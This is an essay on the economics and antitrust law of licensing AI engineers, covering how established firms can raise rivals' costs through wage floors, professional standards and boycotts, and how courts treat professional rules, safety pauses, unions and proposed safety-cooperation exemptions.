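If licensing made AI engineers scarce, companies would have to pay them more. A large company could still gain if its smaller competitors found the increase harder to afford.

A professional body could therefore serve two cartels, one of engineers and one of established companies. Engineers could use it to limit their own numbers and earn more. Established companies could use the engineers' rules to weaken newer competitors and then charge customers more, and the engineers could help them do this without meaning to.

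### The coal companies and the miners' union

Economists speak of "raising rivals' costs" when a company gains by making its competitors' work more expensive. A well-known example comes from American coal mining. The trustees of the miners' welfare fund sued a small firm, Phillips Brothers Coal Company, for about $55,000 in payments due under the national wage agreement of 1950. Phillips replied that the agreement was part of a conspiracy between the United Mine Workers union and the large coal companies.

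According to Phillips, the union and the large companies thought the industry was producing too much coal and agreed to solve this by eliminating the small companies. The union would demand the same wages from every company, whether or not it could afford them. It would also let the large companies replace many miners with machines, and wages would rise as the machines made the remaining miners more productive.

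Phillips said the union and the companies had also persuaded the government to set a high minimum wage for firms with contracts to supply the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity producer. Small firms could still sell to the TVA without a long-term contract, so the union and the companies urged it to buy less coal that way.

The jury awarded Phillips $90,000, which American competition law automatically triples. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had let the jury treat the lobbying alone as an illegal conspiracy. Companies and unions may lobby together even if they hope to destroy a competitor. But the Court also held that a union loses its exemption from competition law if it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage on others. A union may still demand the same wage from every employer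 as its own policy, even if it suspects that some cannot survive.

The Court gave no opinion on whether the evidence proved such an agreement. Another small producer later convinced a jury that there had been one. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld damages of $2.4 million, tripled to $7.2 million, against the union and a large coal company in *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company* (1970).

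The economist Oliver Williamson analysed the Pennington case in 1968. *Minimum Wages as a Barrier to Entry* (Bachmann, Bauer and Kroeger, 2012) summarises his model, in which the large company relies mostly on machinery and its small competitors mostly on labour.

Suppose a small mine spends $3.00 on labour and $1.20 on everything else to produce a ton of coal, while a mechanised mine spends $1.00 on labour and $3.00 on everything else. If customers need coal from both, the price has to cover the small mine's costs of $4.20, and the mechanised mine makes 20 cents a ton. A 20% wage rise adds 60 cents to the small mine's costs and 20 cents to the mechanised mine's. If customers still need some coal from small mines, the price rises to $4.80, so the wage rise triples the mechanised mine's profit to 60 cents a ton.

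This works only if every competitor has to pay the higher wage. Customers must also be unable to switch easily to imports or a substitute, or the price will not rise enough.

Deutsche Post, the former German postal monopoly, was in a similar position when it supported a minimum wage for postal workers. The wage took effect in 2008, after the government opened the market to competitors. Deutsche Post already had a delivery network and most of the customers, so it could afford higher wages than a newcomer. Heitzler and Wey, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed (Labor) Costs*, conclude that minimum wages of this kind are an effective way to deter entry. After a federal court rejected the wage floor, the company sought a new one, according to Post & Parcel's *Deutsche Post to push for new wage floor*. Its chief executive asked, "Is it right, in a declining market, just to compete on salary costs?" A new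 wage floor would have benefited his company whether or not he meant this sincerely.

Bachmann and colleagues also analysed a survey of 800 German firms in eight service industries, which asked managers whether a minimum wage of €7.50 would be too low, appropriate or too high. They found some evidence that more productive firms were more supportive of a minimum wage. Support was also higher where new competitors could enter easily, especially in eastern Germany, where firms feared competition from nearby lower-wage countries. The survey did not test whether minimum wages kept competitors out.

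### What a licence would cost a start-up

Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing raises hourly pay by about 15% on average. Suppose an AI start-up spends 60% of its $10 million annual budget on engineers, while an established company spends 15% of its $10 billion annual budget on engineers and most of the rest on computing. A 15% pay rise would add 9% to the start-up's costs and 2.25% to the established company's.

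If the start-up and the established company had each been spending $100 to provide the same service, the start-up would now spend $109 and the established company $102.25. The established company could charge $108, less than the start-up's costs, and make $5.75 on each sale.

The law professor Thomas Krattenmaker and the economist Steven Salop propose a two-step test for conduct that may unfairly exclude competitors. The first step is whether it unavoidably and significantly raises competitors' costs, and the second is whether this lets the other firms raise prices. An extra 9% in costs would probably pass the first step. The second depends on how many large companies there are. If two of them had the same costs, they could undercut each other from $108 down to about $102.25. Start-ups would still struggle, but neither large company would make the extra profit.

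The effect also depends on the kind of start-up. One that trains its own large models spends heavily on computing too, so a pay rise would put it at little disadvantage. A start-up that builds products on another company's model would suffer more. But the start-up may be a customer of that company, which would then have less reason to harm it unless the two sell similar products.

A licensing law could impose costs besides higher pay. The table compares higher pay with two other hypothetical requirements for the same two companies.

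| Requirement | Extra yearly cost to the start-up | Extra yearly cost to the established company |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed engineers, whose pay rises by 15% | $900,000 (9%) | $225 million (2.25%) |
| One additional licensed engineer to approve products | $230,000 (2.3%) | $230,000 (0.002%) |
| A licence for the company, costing $2 million a year | $2 million (20%) | $2 million (0.02%) |

A rise in engineers' pay would cost the established company far more in dollars than a company licence would. It would therefore prefer that the government license companies, unless higher prices or new customers made up the difference.

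This could change if a professional body made an AI version of the alleged coal bargain, agreeing not to oppose the use of AI agents in return for higher pay for the engineers who remained. Large companies have the most computing power and could probably replace staff fastest, so the pay rise would cost them less each year. Customers would then have fewer companies to choose from, and fewer people would be checking the systems.

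### The case for a portable licence

Sharma argues that licensing engineers would weaken the large companies. An engineer could leave one of them, start a competitor and use the licence to prove their competence to investors and customers. If the government licensed companies or models instead, talented engineers would have to gather at the few companies that held a licence. Sharma notes that the AI industry has supported a new agency to license AI systems, as one would expect from the table.

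She also expects a profession to make companies share more of what they know. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new medical techniques for personal gain. After the profession took this position, a law stopped patent holders from enforcing patents on surgical procedures against medical professionals. Similarly, if AI engineers had a duty to share information about serious risks and promising precautions, a start-up would not have to rediscover everything that a large laboratory already knew about safety.

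Her comparison with company licences is convincing for very small companies. By the table's figures, licensing engineers costs the start-up less than half as much as licensing the company. But the cost of higher pay grows with the business. For a company that spends 60% of its budget on engineers, a 15% pay rise costs more than a $2 million company licence once the budget exceeds about $22 million.

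The argument is weaker if the alternative is no licensing. Investors can already see that a founder has worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which probably tells them more than a licence showing that the founder met a minimum standard. A licence would be more useful to a capable founder who hasn't worked at a well-known company. But if licensed engineers were scarce, that founder would have to compete with the large companies to hire them.

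Sharma expects employers to pay for their engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. A start-up would have to pay too, and an insurer might charge it more because it had no safety record. The research exemption would help founders by letting them build a prototype before paying for licensed staff, but they would still need a licence to sell it.

### How a boiler code harmed a competitor

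Established companies can also use a profession's technical standards against a competitor. At the time of the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the society had over 90,000 members and published more than 400 codes and standards. The codes and standards were only advisory, but 46 states had adopted its boiler code.

The code required every heating boiler to have a device that cut off the fuel before the water fell too low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s a small company called Hydrolevel introduced one with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not shut off the boiler unnecessarily. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important M&M customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

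An M&M vice president, John James, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and other M&M officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the letter so that the answer would be no, and another M&M executive sent it. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer.

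Hardin's reply warned that a delay gave no "positive assurance" that the water would stay above a dangerous level. This was misleading, because placing the device higher on the boiler would leave time for the delay. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it. M&M instructed its sales staff to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

By the time Hydrolevel complained in 1972, James chaired the subcommittee, and he reported its recommendation on the complaint to the main committee. ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays but added a warning that James had suggested, and customers remained reluctant to buy. After the Wall Street Journal described the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in drafting the letter became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

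Hydrolevel sued. It kept the lawsuit but sold everything else it owned for salvage value. M&M's side settled for $725,000, and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, settled for $75,000. The trial court ordered ASME to pay about $7.5 million, but an appeals court found the damages excessive and ordered them recalculated.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that ASME was liable, even though James and Hardin had acted for M&M's benefit. Customers had trusted the answer because it came from ASME, and only ASME could change its procedures to prevent similar abuse. If a society were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out what its officials were doing.

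The three dissenting judges pointed out that ASME received between 20,000 and 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and feared that it might stop answering them. ASME instead began publishing its written answers, and the review that came with publication led to corrections in a few cases.

James's employer, M&M, had more than 70% of the market. In 1973 an M&M executive recommended keeping James because he was skilled at getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and described this as a planned strategy.

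A professional body can help an established company without the power to stop anyone from practising, as ASME did. A voluntary society of AI engineers could do similar damage if governments or large customers adopted its standards. If a start-up tested its models with automated tools instead of a large team of people, an engineer from an established company could write the society's official answer saying that automated tests were inadequate. Outsiders could see the flaw in Hardin's reply by thinking about where to put the device, but they would find the answer about AI testing much harder to judge because researchers disagree about which tests are adequate.

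### Who would write the standards

Most of the people qualified to write AI standards probably work for companies. By Sharma's figures, about a third of the new AI PhDs who went into either industry or academia chose industry in 2011, and more than two-thirds did in 2021. Even a board that picked its experts at random would probably have a majority from industry.

Large companies can also spare people for committee work more easily. If work on a standard takes up one engineer's time for one day a week, a start-up with ten engineers loses 2% of its engineering time, while a company with 5,000 engineers loses 0.004%.

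AI companies have already tried to influence legislation. Sharma says that OpenAI persuaded European regulators to drop many of the restrictions proposed for the AI Act, and that the industry often lobbies for rules that would limit competition. This evidence concerns laws rather than technical standards, and a company that lobbies for weaker rules may not be trying to harm start-ups, which may benefit from them too. But a company that lobbies legislators has just as much reason to influence a standards committee, where fewer outsiders are watching.

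Sharma suggests that the licensing board could have as many non-practising engineers as practising ones. This would reduce the influence of people who gain from scarce licences, but a retired engineer may still own shares in a former employer. In the boiler case, Hardin worked for an insurer controlled by the conglomerate ITT, which bought M&M within a year of the meeting. A board would therefore need to know where its members worked, what shares they held and who owned their employers.

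### Rules that would help or harm newcomers

Established companies would gain most if they controlled how people qualified. Suppose every applicant had to work for two years under a licensed engineer, a rule similar to one California once had for accountants. If most licensed engineers worked for frontier AI companies, those companies would decide who could enter the profession and start a competing business. A board could avoid this by accepting experience at universities and start-ups, or by letting applicants qualify through an exam alone.

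The board would also have to protect engineers who left their employers. A company could file a complaint against a departing engineer, and investors might hesitate to back the engineer while the case was open. The licence would be portable in practice only if the engineer could keep working during an ordinary investigation and the board dismissed weak complaints quickly.

Small companies could share the cost of a licensed signatory. If five start-ups shared one who earned $230,000, each would pay $46,000, or about 0.5% of a $10 million budget. The signatory would know each system less well, so sharing one would suit simple products better than powerful models.

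Standards that specify a result leave newcomers free to find a cheaper way to achieve it. For example, a rule could say what share of tumours a diagnostic tool must detect, without saying how to build or test it. Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the safety of the most capable models, so a committee might have to prescribe methods for them. Its members would tend to know their own employers' methods best. The committee should at least publish each question, the answer and the names of everyone who helped write either. It could also let a company appeal to experts with no financial interest in a competitor.

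Protecting start-ups from higher pay is harder, because the extra income also gives members a reason to fear expulsion. A refundable deposit could deter them instead, but an engineer with valuable shares in OpenAI could raise the money much more easily than a recent graduate who wanted to start a company.

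## What competition law lets a professional body forbid

A company that loses business because of a professional body's rules can sue the body, as Hydrolevel did over the boiler code. Since 1975, American judges have decided which professional rules break competition (antitrust) law. They usually tolerate rules about the quality of members' work, but not rules about its price or quantity. They have also rejected public safety as a reason for suppressing competition, which is a problem for a body that exists to promote safety.

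### The two American tests

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. Almost any agreement restrains somebody, so courts forbid only unreasonable ones and use two tests to identify them.

Courts condemn some kinds of agreement without studying their effects or motives, because such agreements nearly always harm customers. These agreements, which lawyers call illegal per se, include those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, along with some boycotts. If ten AI consultants agree to charge at least $300 an hour, they break the law even if they spend all the extra money on safety tests.

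Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which compares the harm an agreement does to competition with the good it does. The challenger must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants may then argue that the agreement also improves competition, perhaps by giving customers information they need to compare sellers. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit. If the ten consultants agreed to report their test results in the same format, a court would apply the rule of reason, and the consultants would probably win because clients could compare their work more easily.

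The test a court applies often decides the case. Defendants rarely win once a court has classed their agreement as price-fixing, whereas many challengers under the rule of reason lose at the first step because they cannot prove enough harm.

### How courts have treated the professions

In 1971 a couple named Goldfarb were buying a house in Virginia and needed a lawyer to check the seller's title. The lawyer they asked quoted the minimum fee in the county bar association's schedule. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied would charge less. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the schedule was illegal price-fixing and rejected the argument that a learned profession was exempt from the Sherman Act. But the Court added in a footnote that, because professions also serve the public, courts might have to treat some of their practices differently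 from those of a business.

NSPE, the professional engineers' society, relied on this footnote three years later to defend its code of ethics, which forbade members to compete for work on price. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to deceptively low bids and tempt engineers to do dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down the ban and called the safety argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good, and that an exception for dangerous goods and services would in effect repeal the law. According to MTSU's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Court also held that freedom of speech and association did not protect the ban. The society could no longer stop engineers from bidding on price, though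 Quinn (1980) told his fellow engineers in *The United States Supreme Court Decision* that they did not have to start.

The Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument, which was close to the theory that professionals stay honest because they have extra income to lose. A private body of AI engineers therefore could not justify fixing fees by arguing that members need something to lose if expelled. It would have to rely on members' reputations or on deposits, or persuade a legislature to restrict entry.

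A group of dentists in Indiana agreed not to send X-rays to their patients' insurers, who wanted them to check whether treatment had been necessary. The dentists said this protected patients from insurers who might refuse to pay for good care. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason but still ruled against the dentists. It did not accept that customers with more information would make worse choices. AI engineers would be in a similar position if they agreed to withhold safety results from customers who might misread them.

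The Court was stricter still with a boycott over pay. In 1983 about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly defended poor people accused of crimes, refused to take new cases. The city was paying them $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it, and within about two weeks it agreed to pay $35. Their clients may have benefited, since higher pay could attract better lawyers, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Court condemned the boycott outright because the lawyers were competitors withholding their services to get a higher price. It distinguished them from civil rights campaigners who had boycotted white merchants in Mississippi without seeking any special economic advantage for themselves. Self-employed AI engineers who refused unsafe work while demanding higher fees would look much more like the lawyers than the campaigners.

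A California dentists' association had a code of ethics that restricted advertisements promising low prices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, found the restrictions illegal. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court held that they deserved a full review under the rule of reason, even though the dentists stood to gain from weaker competition. Patients find it hard to judge dental work or check what dentists say about prices, so a rule against misleading advertisements might help them choose.

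Licensing boards can sometimes avoid both tests, because federal antitrust law does not apply to a state's own policies. In North Carolina, six of the eight members of the dental board had to be practising dentists. After dentists complained that non-dentists were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the non-dentists to stop, often warning that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry, but the non-dentists left the market.

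In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the state's dental board was not immune from antitrust law. A state board controlled by practitioners is immune only if the state has clearly adopted a policy of limiting competition and actively supervises how the board carries it out. Someone outside the trade must review the substance of the board's decisions and be able to veto or change them. The Court was concerned that people who earn their living in a market may confuse their own interests with the state's policy, though it did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

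### The argument for a ban on unsafe AI

In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe (2021) asks whether a professional body could forbid its members to build unsafe AI. When competitors agree not to make a certain product, courts usually condemn the agreement outright. But O'Keefe finds a plausible argument that they would judge a profession's ban by the rule of reason instead.

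The ban would have to come from a professional body comparable to the American Medical Association. The ban could not directly affect prices or output, and it would have to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying.

O'Keefe thinks AI engineers could qualify as a profession, since the Supreme Court has already called engineering one. He also distinguishes between limiting how many tools engineers build and refusing to build a dangerous kind. Engineers who agreed to build 100 diagnostic tools a year instead of 200 could profit from the shortage by charging more for each. But if they refused to build any tool of a dangerous kind, they would have none to sell at a higher price. The ban could still raise their income if customers bought a safer, more expensive tool from them instead.

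O'Keefe argues that the market fails because engineers know much better than their clients whether an AI system is safe. This argument is more convincing when the client is a hospital buying a diagnostic tool than when it is a frontier AI company that employs the engineers.

O'Keefe says the benefits must go to customers, and that protecting the public from unsafe AI does not count as such a benefit. Hospitals buying a tool to detect tumours would benefit from a test that shows how often it misses them, but a test that shows whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon mostly protects people who never bought the model. Protecting the public is the best reason for licensing AI engineers, but it is therefore a poor defence in an American antitrust case.

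O'Keefe considers the closest precedent to be an American Medical Association (AMA) ethics rule against doctors associating professionally with anyone who practised unscientific medicine. The AMA applied the rule to chiropractors. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the AMA's concern for patients was enough to avoid outright condemnation. The AMA still lost the case, partly because it had not shown that a less restrictive policy would have failed to protect patients. A professional body could therefore cite *Wilk* to argue that its rules should not be condemned outright, but it might still lose under the test that applies instead.

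Engineers' codes of ethics are more encouraging. NSPE tells members to withdraw from a project if the client or employer insists on plans that break engineering standards. Its ethics board has advised that it would be unethical for an engineer to remove emergency exit lights from a design to save money, or for a computer engineer to write software that understated pollution from power stations. O'Keefe knows of no antitrust case against such a code apart from the one about bidding. But these rules cost employers fairly little. A ban that stopped the release of a model worth billions of dollars would give someone a much stronger reason to sue.

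O'Keefe does not claim that a ban on unsafe AI would be legal or would survive the rule of reason. He does think it would help that engineers arguably have no financial interest in the ban. That premise is doubtful in 2026, because many engineers hold shares in their employers and would gain if the ban delayed a rival.

### Four rules an AI body might adopt

The table shows how American courts would probably treat four rules if a private professional body adopted them. No court has ruled on any of these rules for AI engineers.

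| Rule | Likely test | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Members may not approve a model before a particular safety test | Rule of reason | Low if the test is fair |
| Members may not work for a named company | Either test, depending on what members gain | High |
| No more than 5,000 people may be members, and customers may hire only members | Illegal outright | Very high |
| Members must stop training new models for six months | Either test | High |

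A required safety test carries the least legal risk because it leaves companies free to compete on everything else. If any competent company can run the test for $20,000, it hardly reduces competition, and a challenger would probably fail at the first step, which is to show that it does. The body would then not need to prove that the test benefits customers, so it would matter less that the test mainly protects people who aren't customers. A test that only two companies had enough computing power to run would be much harder to defend.

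How the body chooses the test also matters. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a competing plastic pipe, which the association rejected by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled against the steel company that had been sued, but said private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps out people with an interest in blocking a competitor. An AI body should therefore keep engineers from voting on tests that would mainly affect their employers' rivals.

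A professional body that forbids its members to work for a named company is organising a boycott. American courts do not condemn every boycott outright. If the engineers gained nothing from theirs, a court might apply the rule of reason, which means weighing the boycott's effects on competition before deciding whether it is legal. But if some members work for the company's competitors, the body has cut off the supply of labour to a rival of their employers. The Supreme Court ruled in 1941 against dress manufacturers who boycotted shops for selling copied designs, although the manufacturers said they were stopping piracy.

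The body could achieve much the same thing with less legal risk by forbidding members to approve any model without the required test, instead of naming a company they must refuse to work for. Members would then have to refuse approval work at every company that skips the test. A company could get its engineers back by running the test, and the body would never have to decide which company deserves punishment.

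A cap on licences is the hardest of the four rules to defend, because it directly limits output. The argument that scarcity helps enforcement would probably fail, as NSPE's argument did. A state licensing board might be able to impose a cap if the state had adopted the policy and actively supervised it. If the legislature itself enacted the cap, antitrust law would normally not apply. Sharma's federal board could not use the states' immunity and would need authority from Congress. Competition law therefore prevents a private guild from limiting the number of engineers, but it gives the public little protection from a government that does so for the guild.

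A shared pause in training is legally dangerous, even though it may have the strongest safety case. Suppose four companies each spend $1 billion a month on developing new models. A three-month pause would save them $12 billion together, while their customers kept paying the same subscriptions for older models. The companies might sincerely want the time for safety research, but companies that wanted only the savings would make the same agreement.

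Four chatbot subscribers made this objection in a lawsuit filed in September 2026. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the four, who subscribe to the companies' chatbots, sued less than a week later. They say that an agreement to progress more slowly than competition would require reduces the value of what they pay for. The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

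The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay may not be enough. A professional code that ordered members to stop training would make this easier to prove, because the code is itself a written agreement. A rule that forbade training only until a company had securely contained its models would be easier to defend, since any company could resume once it complied.

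Engineers may also ask the government to impose a pause, since the *Pennington* ruling allows joint lobbying. According to Huamani, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs cite the statement as an early sign of coordination, but they too say asking for regulation is acceptable.

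### When engineers act as a union

American law lets employees act together in many ways that independent professionals may not. The Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 protect unions and strikes from most antitrust claims. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that this exemption applies as long as a union pursues its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. A union can therefore strike for higher pay, but the Washington lawyers could not because they were independent contractors. The Indiana dentists had called their federation a union in the hope of avoiding antitrust law, but the law still applied to them.

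Salaried engineers at OpenAI or Google could form a labor union. Its legal position would be strongest if it treated unsafe work as a question of working conditions. For example, it could demand enough time and staff for testing, protection from dismissal for engineers who refuse to approve an untested model, or safeguards against a model that might harm the people working on it. If the company refused, the union could strike.

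A refusal that protected only strangers would be less certain to qualify, because the exemption is for disputes about employment. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan. The Supreme Court later held that one employer's conflict with the union over this refusal was a labour dispute despite its political motive, so a federal court could not simply order the dockworkers back to work. But in another case from the same protest, the Court held that the union had illegally boycotted a company with which it had no labour dispute. AI engineers would probably be safer refusing their own employer's orders than trying to stop work at its suppliers or customers.

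The exemption also depends on who belongs to the organisation and whom it makes agreements with. A union loses it by agreeing with one group of employers to impose terms on others, as in the coal industry case. A professional body that included consultants, company founders and executives would be unlikely to qualify. Senior engineers who supervise others may lack the right to organise under the main federal labour law.

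Engineers might therefore do best with two organisations, a professional body that writes safety tests and a union that organises strikes. Because the union would be exempt from competition law, its members could lawfully use their bargaining power to raise their pay as well as improve safety, and customers would then pay more.

### The European test

European judges give more weight to a profession's public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the European Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch bar association did not break European competition law by forbidding lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The ban restricted competition, since some clients would have liked to get both services from one firm. But lawyers must keep secrets and put their client first, and the Court found that the association could reasonably think the ban necessary for the proper practice of law.

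Under *Wouters*, a court asks what a rule is for, whether the restriction is inherent in pursuing that aim, and whether it goes further than necessary. The aim need not be better competition. A European body could therefore defend a required safety test by arguing that it prevents harm to strangers, which would be a weak argument in America.

The Court has since narrowed the test. In December 2023, in a case about a proposed football Super League, it held that *Wouters* cannot excuse agreements whose object is to restrict competition. The following month it applied this rule to minimum fees set by the Bulgarian bar. Such an agreement must meet stricter conditions. It must create economic benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some real competition in place.

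The body could probably still defend a required safety test under *Wouters* if it applied clear and equal criteria to everyone, but probably not a cap on licences. A shared pause would also be risky, because the European treaty specifically mentions agreements to limit technical development. The legality of a ban on working for a named company would depend on whether the body's real aim was to enforce safety or to weaken a competitor.

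A body made up only of salaried engineers might fall outside European competition law. European courts generally treat an employee as part of the employer's business, so an agreement among employees alone may not count as one between competing businesses. The Dutch lawyers, by contrast, were self-employed. A body that included consultants, or that companies used to coordinate with one another, would be much less likely to escape competition law this way.

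### Proposals to exempt safety cooperation

AI companies have complained for years that antitrust law discourages them from working together on safety. Just Security reports that employees of some leading developers privately cite their lawyers' fears as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Legal uncertainty grew in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses how American policy could allow joint testing, shared information and pooled resources. Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

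The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks, takes this idea further. It would exempt competitors from antitrust law when they share information or help each other solely to reduce serious AI risks, such as cyberweapons or loss of human control. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the training or release of AI systems for the same purpose, if the parties first told the Justice Department which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) reports that House members introduced their own version on 23 July, with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow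 exemption into the annual defence bill.

The Schiff–Banks bill would help most with a shared pause. Its wording covers private organisations generally, so a professional body could probably use it too. But anyone claiming the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that any part of their conduct with another purpose was insubstantial. A body that combined a pause with a pay claim would probably fail that test. The government could also ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase AI risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

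The Senate bill's exemption for sharing information does not permit price-fixing or boycotts. A U.S. House (2026) amendment drafted in June has the same limit. In the Senate bill, this limit does not extend to agreed delays, so a court might have to decide whether engineers could "limit" a company's training by refusing to work there. The bill would also keep the notices secret. Secrecy could protect information about dangerous systems, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether a delay was helping those who agreed to it more than the public.

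Critics think such exemptions would mainly help established companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that companies wanting both new regulations and an exemption were "asking for barriers to entry". Ferguson was giving his personal opinion, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports similar criticism from the administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Amodei had asked only for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies need not wait for one before starting work.

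Many antitrust specialists also think a new exemption is unnecessary. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Most experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted government guidance. One warned that the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against lost competition. Another said industries have long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition.

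Several of the experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A professional body could ask for one before adopting a safety test, without waiting for Congress to act. But a favourable letter would not stop customers or excluded competitors from suing.

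## Outside supervision and voluntary certification

Competition law can stop a professional body from capping its numbers or fixing its fees, but it cannot make the body inspect its members' work or punish careless members. Governments have tried to improve discipline by assigning it to people outside the profession. Other schemes require no licence and rely on customers, insurers or deposits to make bad work expensive.

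### American auditors after 2002

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of its investors, but the company pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year. This gives the auditor a reason to overlook problems. Until 2002, American audit firms addressed this through a peer review system, funded by the profession, in which one firm inspected another every three years. After scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

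The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can fine them or ban them from auditing listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year. Listed companies provide most of its funding, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal financial regulator, appoints its members. Accountants still need a licence from a state board, and a firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company. The reform therefore moved discipline outside the profession without opening auditing to unlicensed people.

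Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether investors trusted company accounts more after the change. If they did, a surprise in reported profits should move the share price further. The researchers compared price movements over the three days around each announcement with how far profits had differed from analysts' forecasts. Once inspections began, the same surprise moved prices almost 20% further, so good news that would once have raised a share price by 5% now raised it by nearly 6%.

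The comparison group was foreign companies listed in the United States, whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Many other rules for American companies changed in the same years, so the researchers also studied small audit firms, which the PCAOB first inspected at different times over three years. Again, investors responded more strongly to a company's profits after its auditor's first inspection. The study measured investors' trust, not the accuracy of the accounts, and did not weigh the benefits against the costs. Two of the three researchers had held posts at the PCAOB, though it did not fund the work.

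Some evidence suggests that auditors changed how they worked. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors criticised their clients' financial controls more often after inspectors had found fault with the auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found that among foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, those whose governments let the PCAOB inspect them did better audits than those whose governments did not.

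Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that PCAOB inspectors found the four largest firms had gathered too little evidence in 8% of the audits examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in one year, which the firm attributes to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

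George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that supervision has weakened. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he points out that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14–17%, not 8%. Under President Trump, the SEC has cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its members. The board's new chair used to work at Ernst & Young. Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative, because the law keeps the inspection process secret.

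The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). It has also proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

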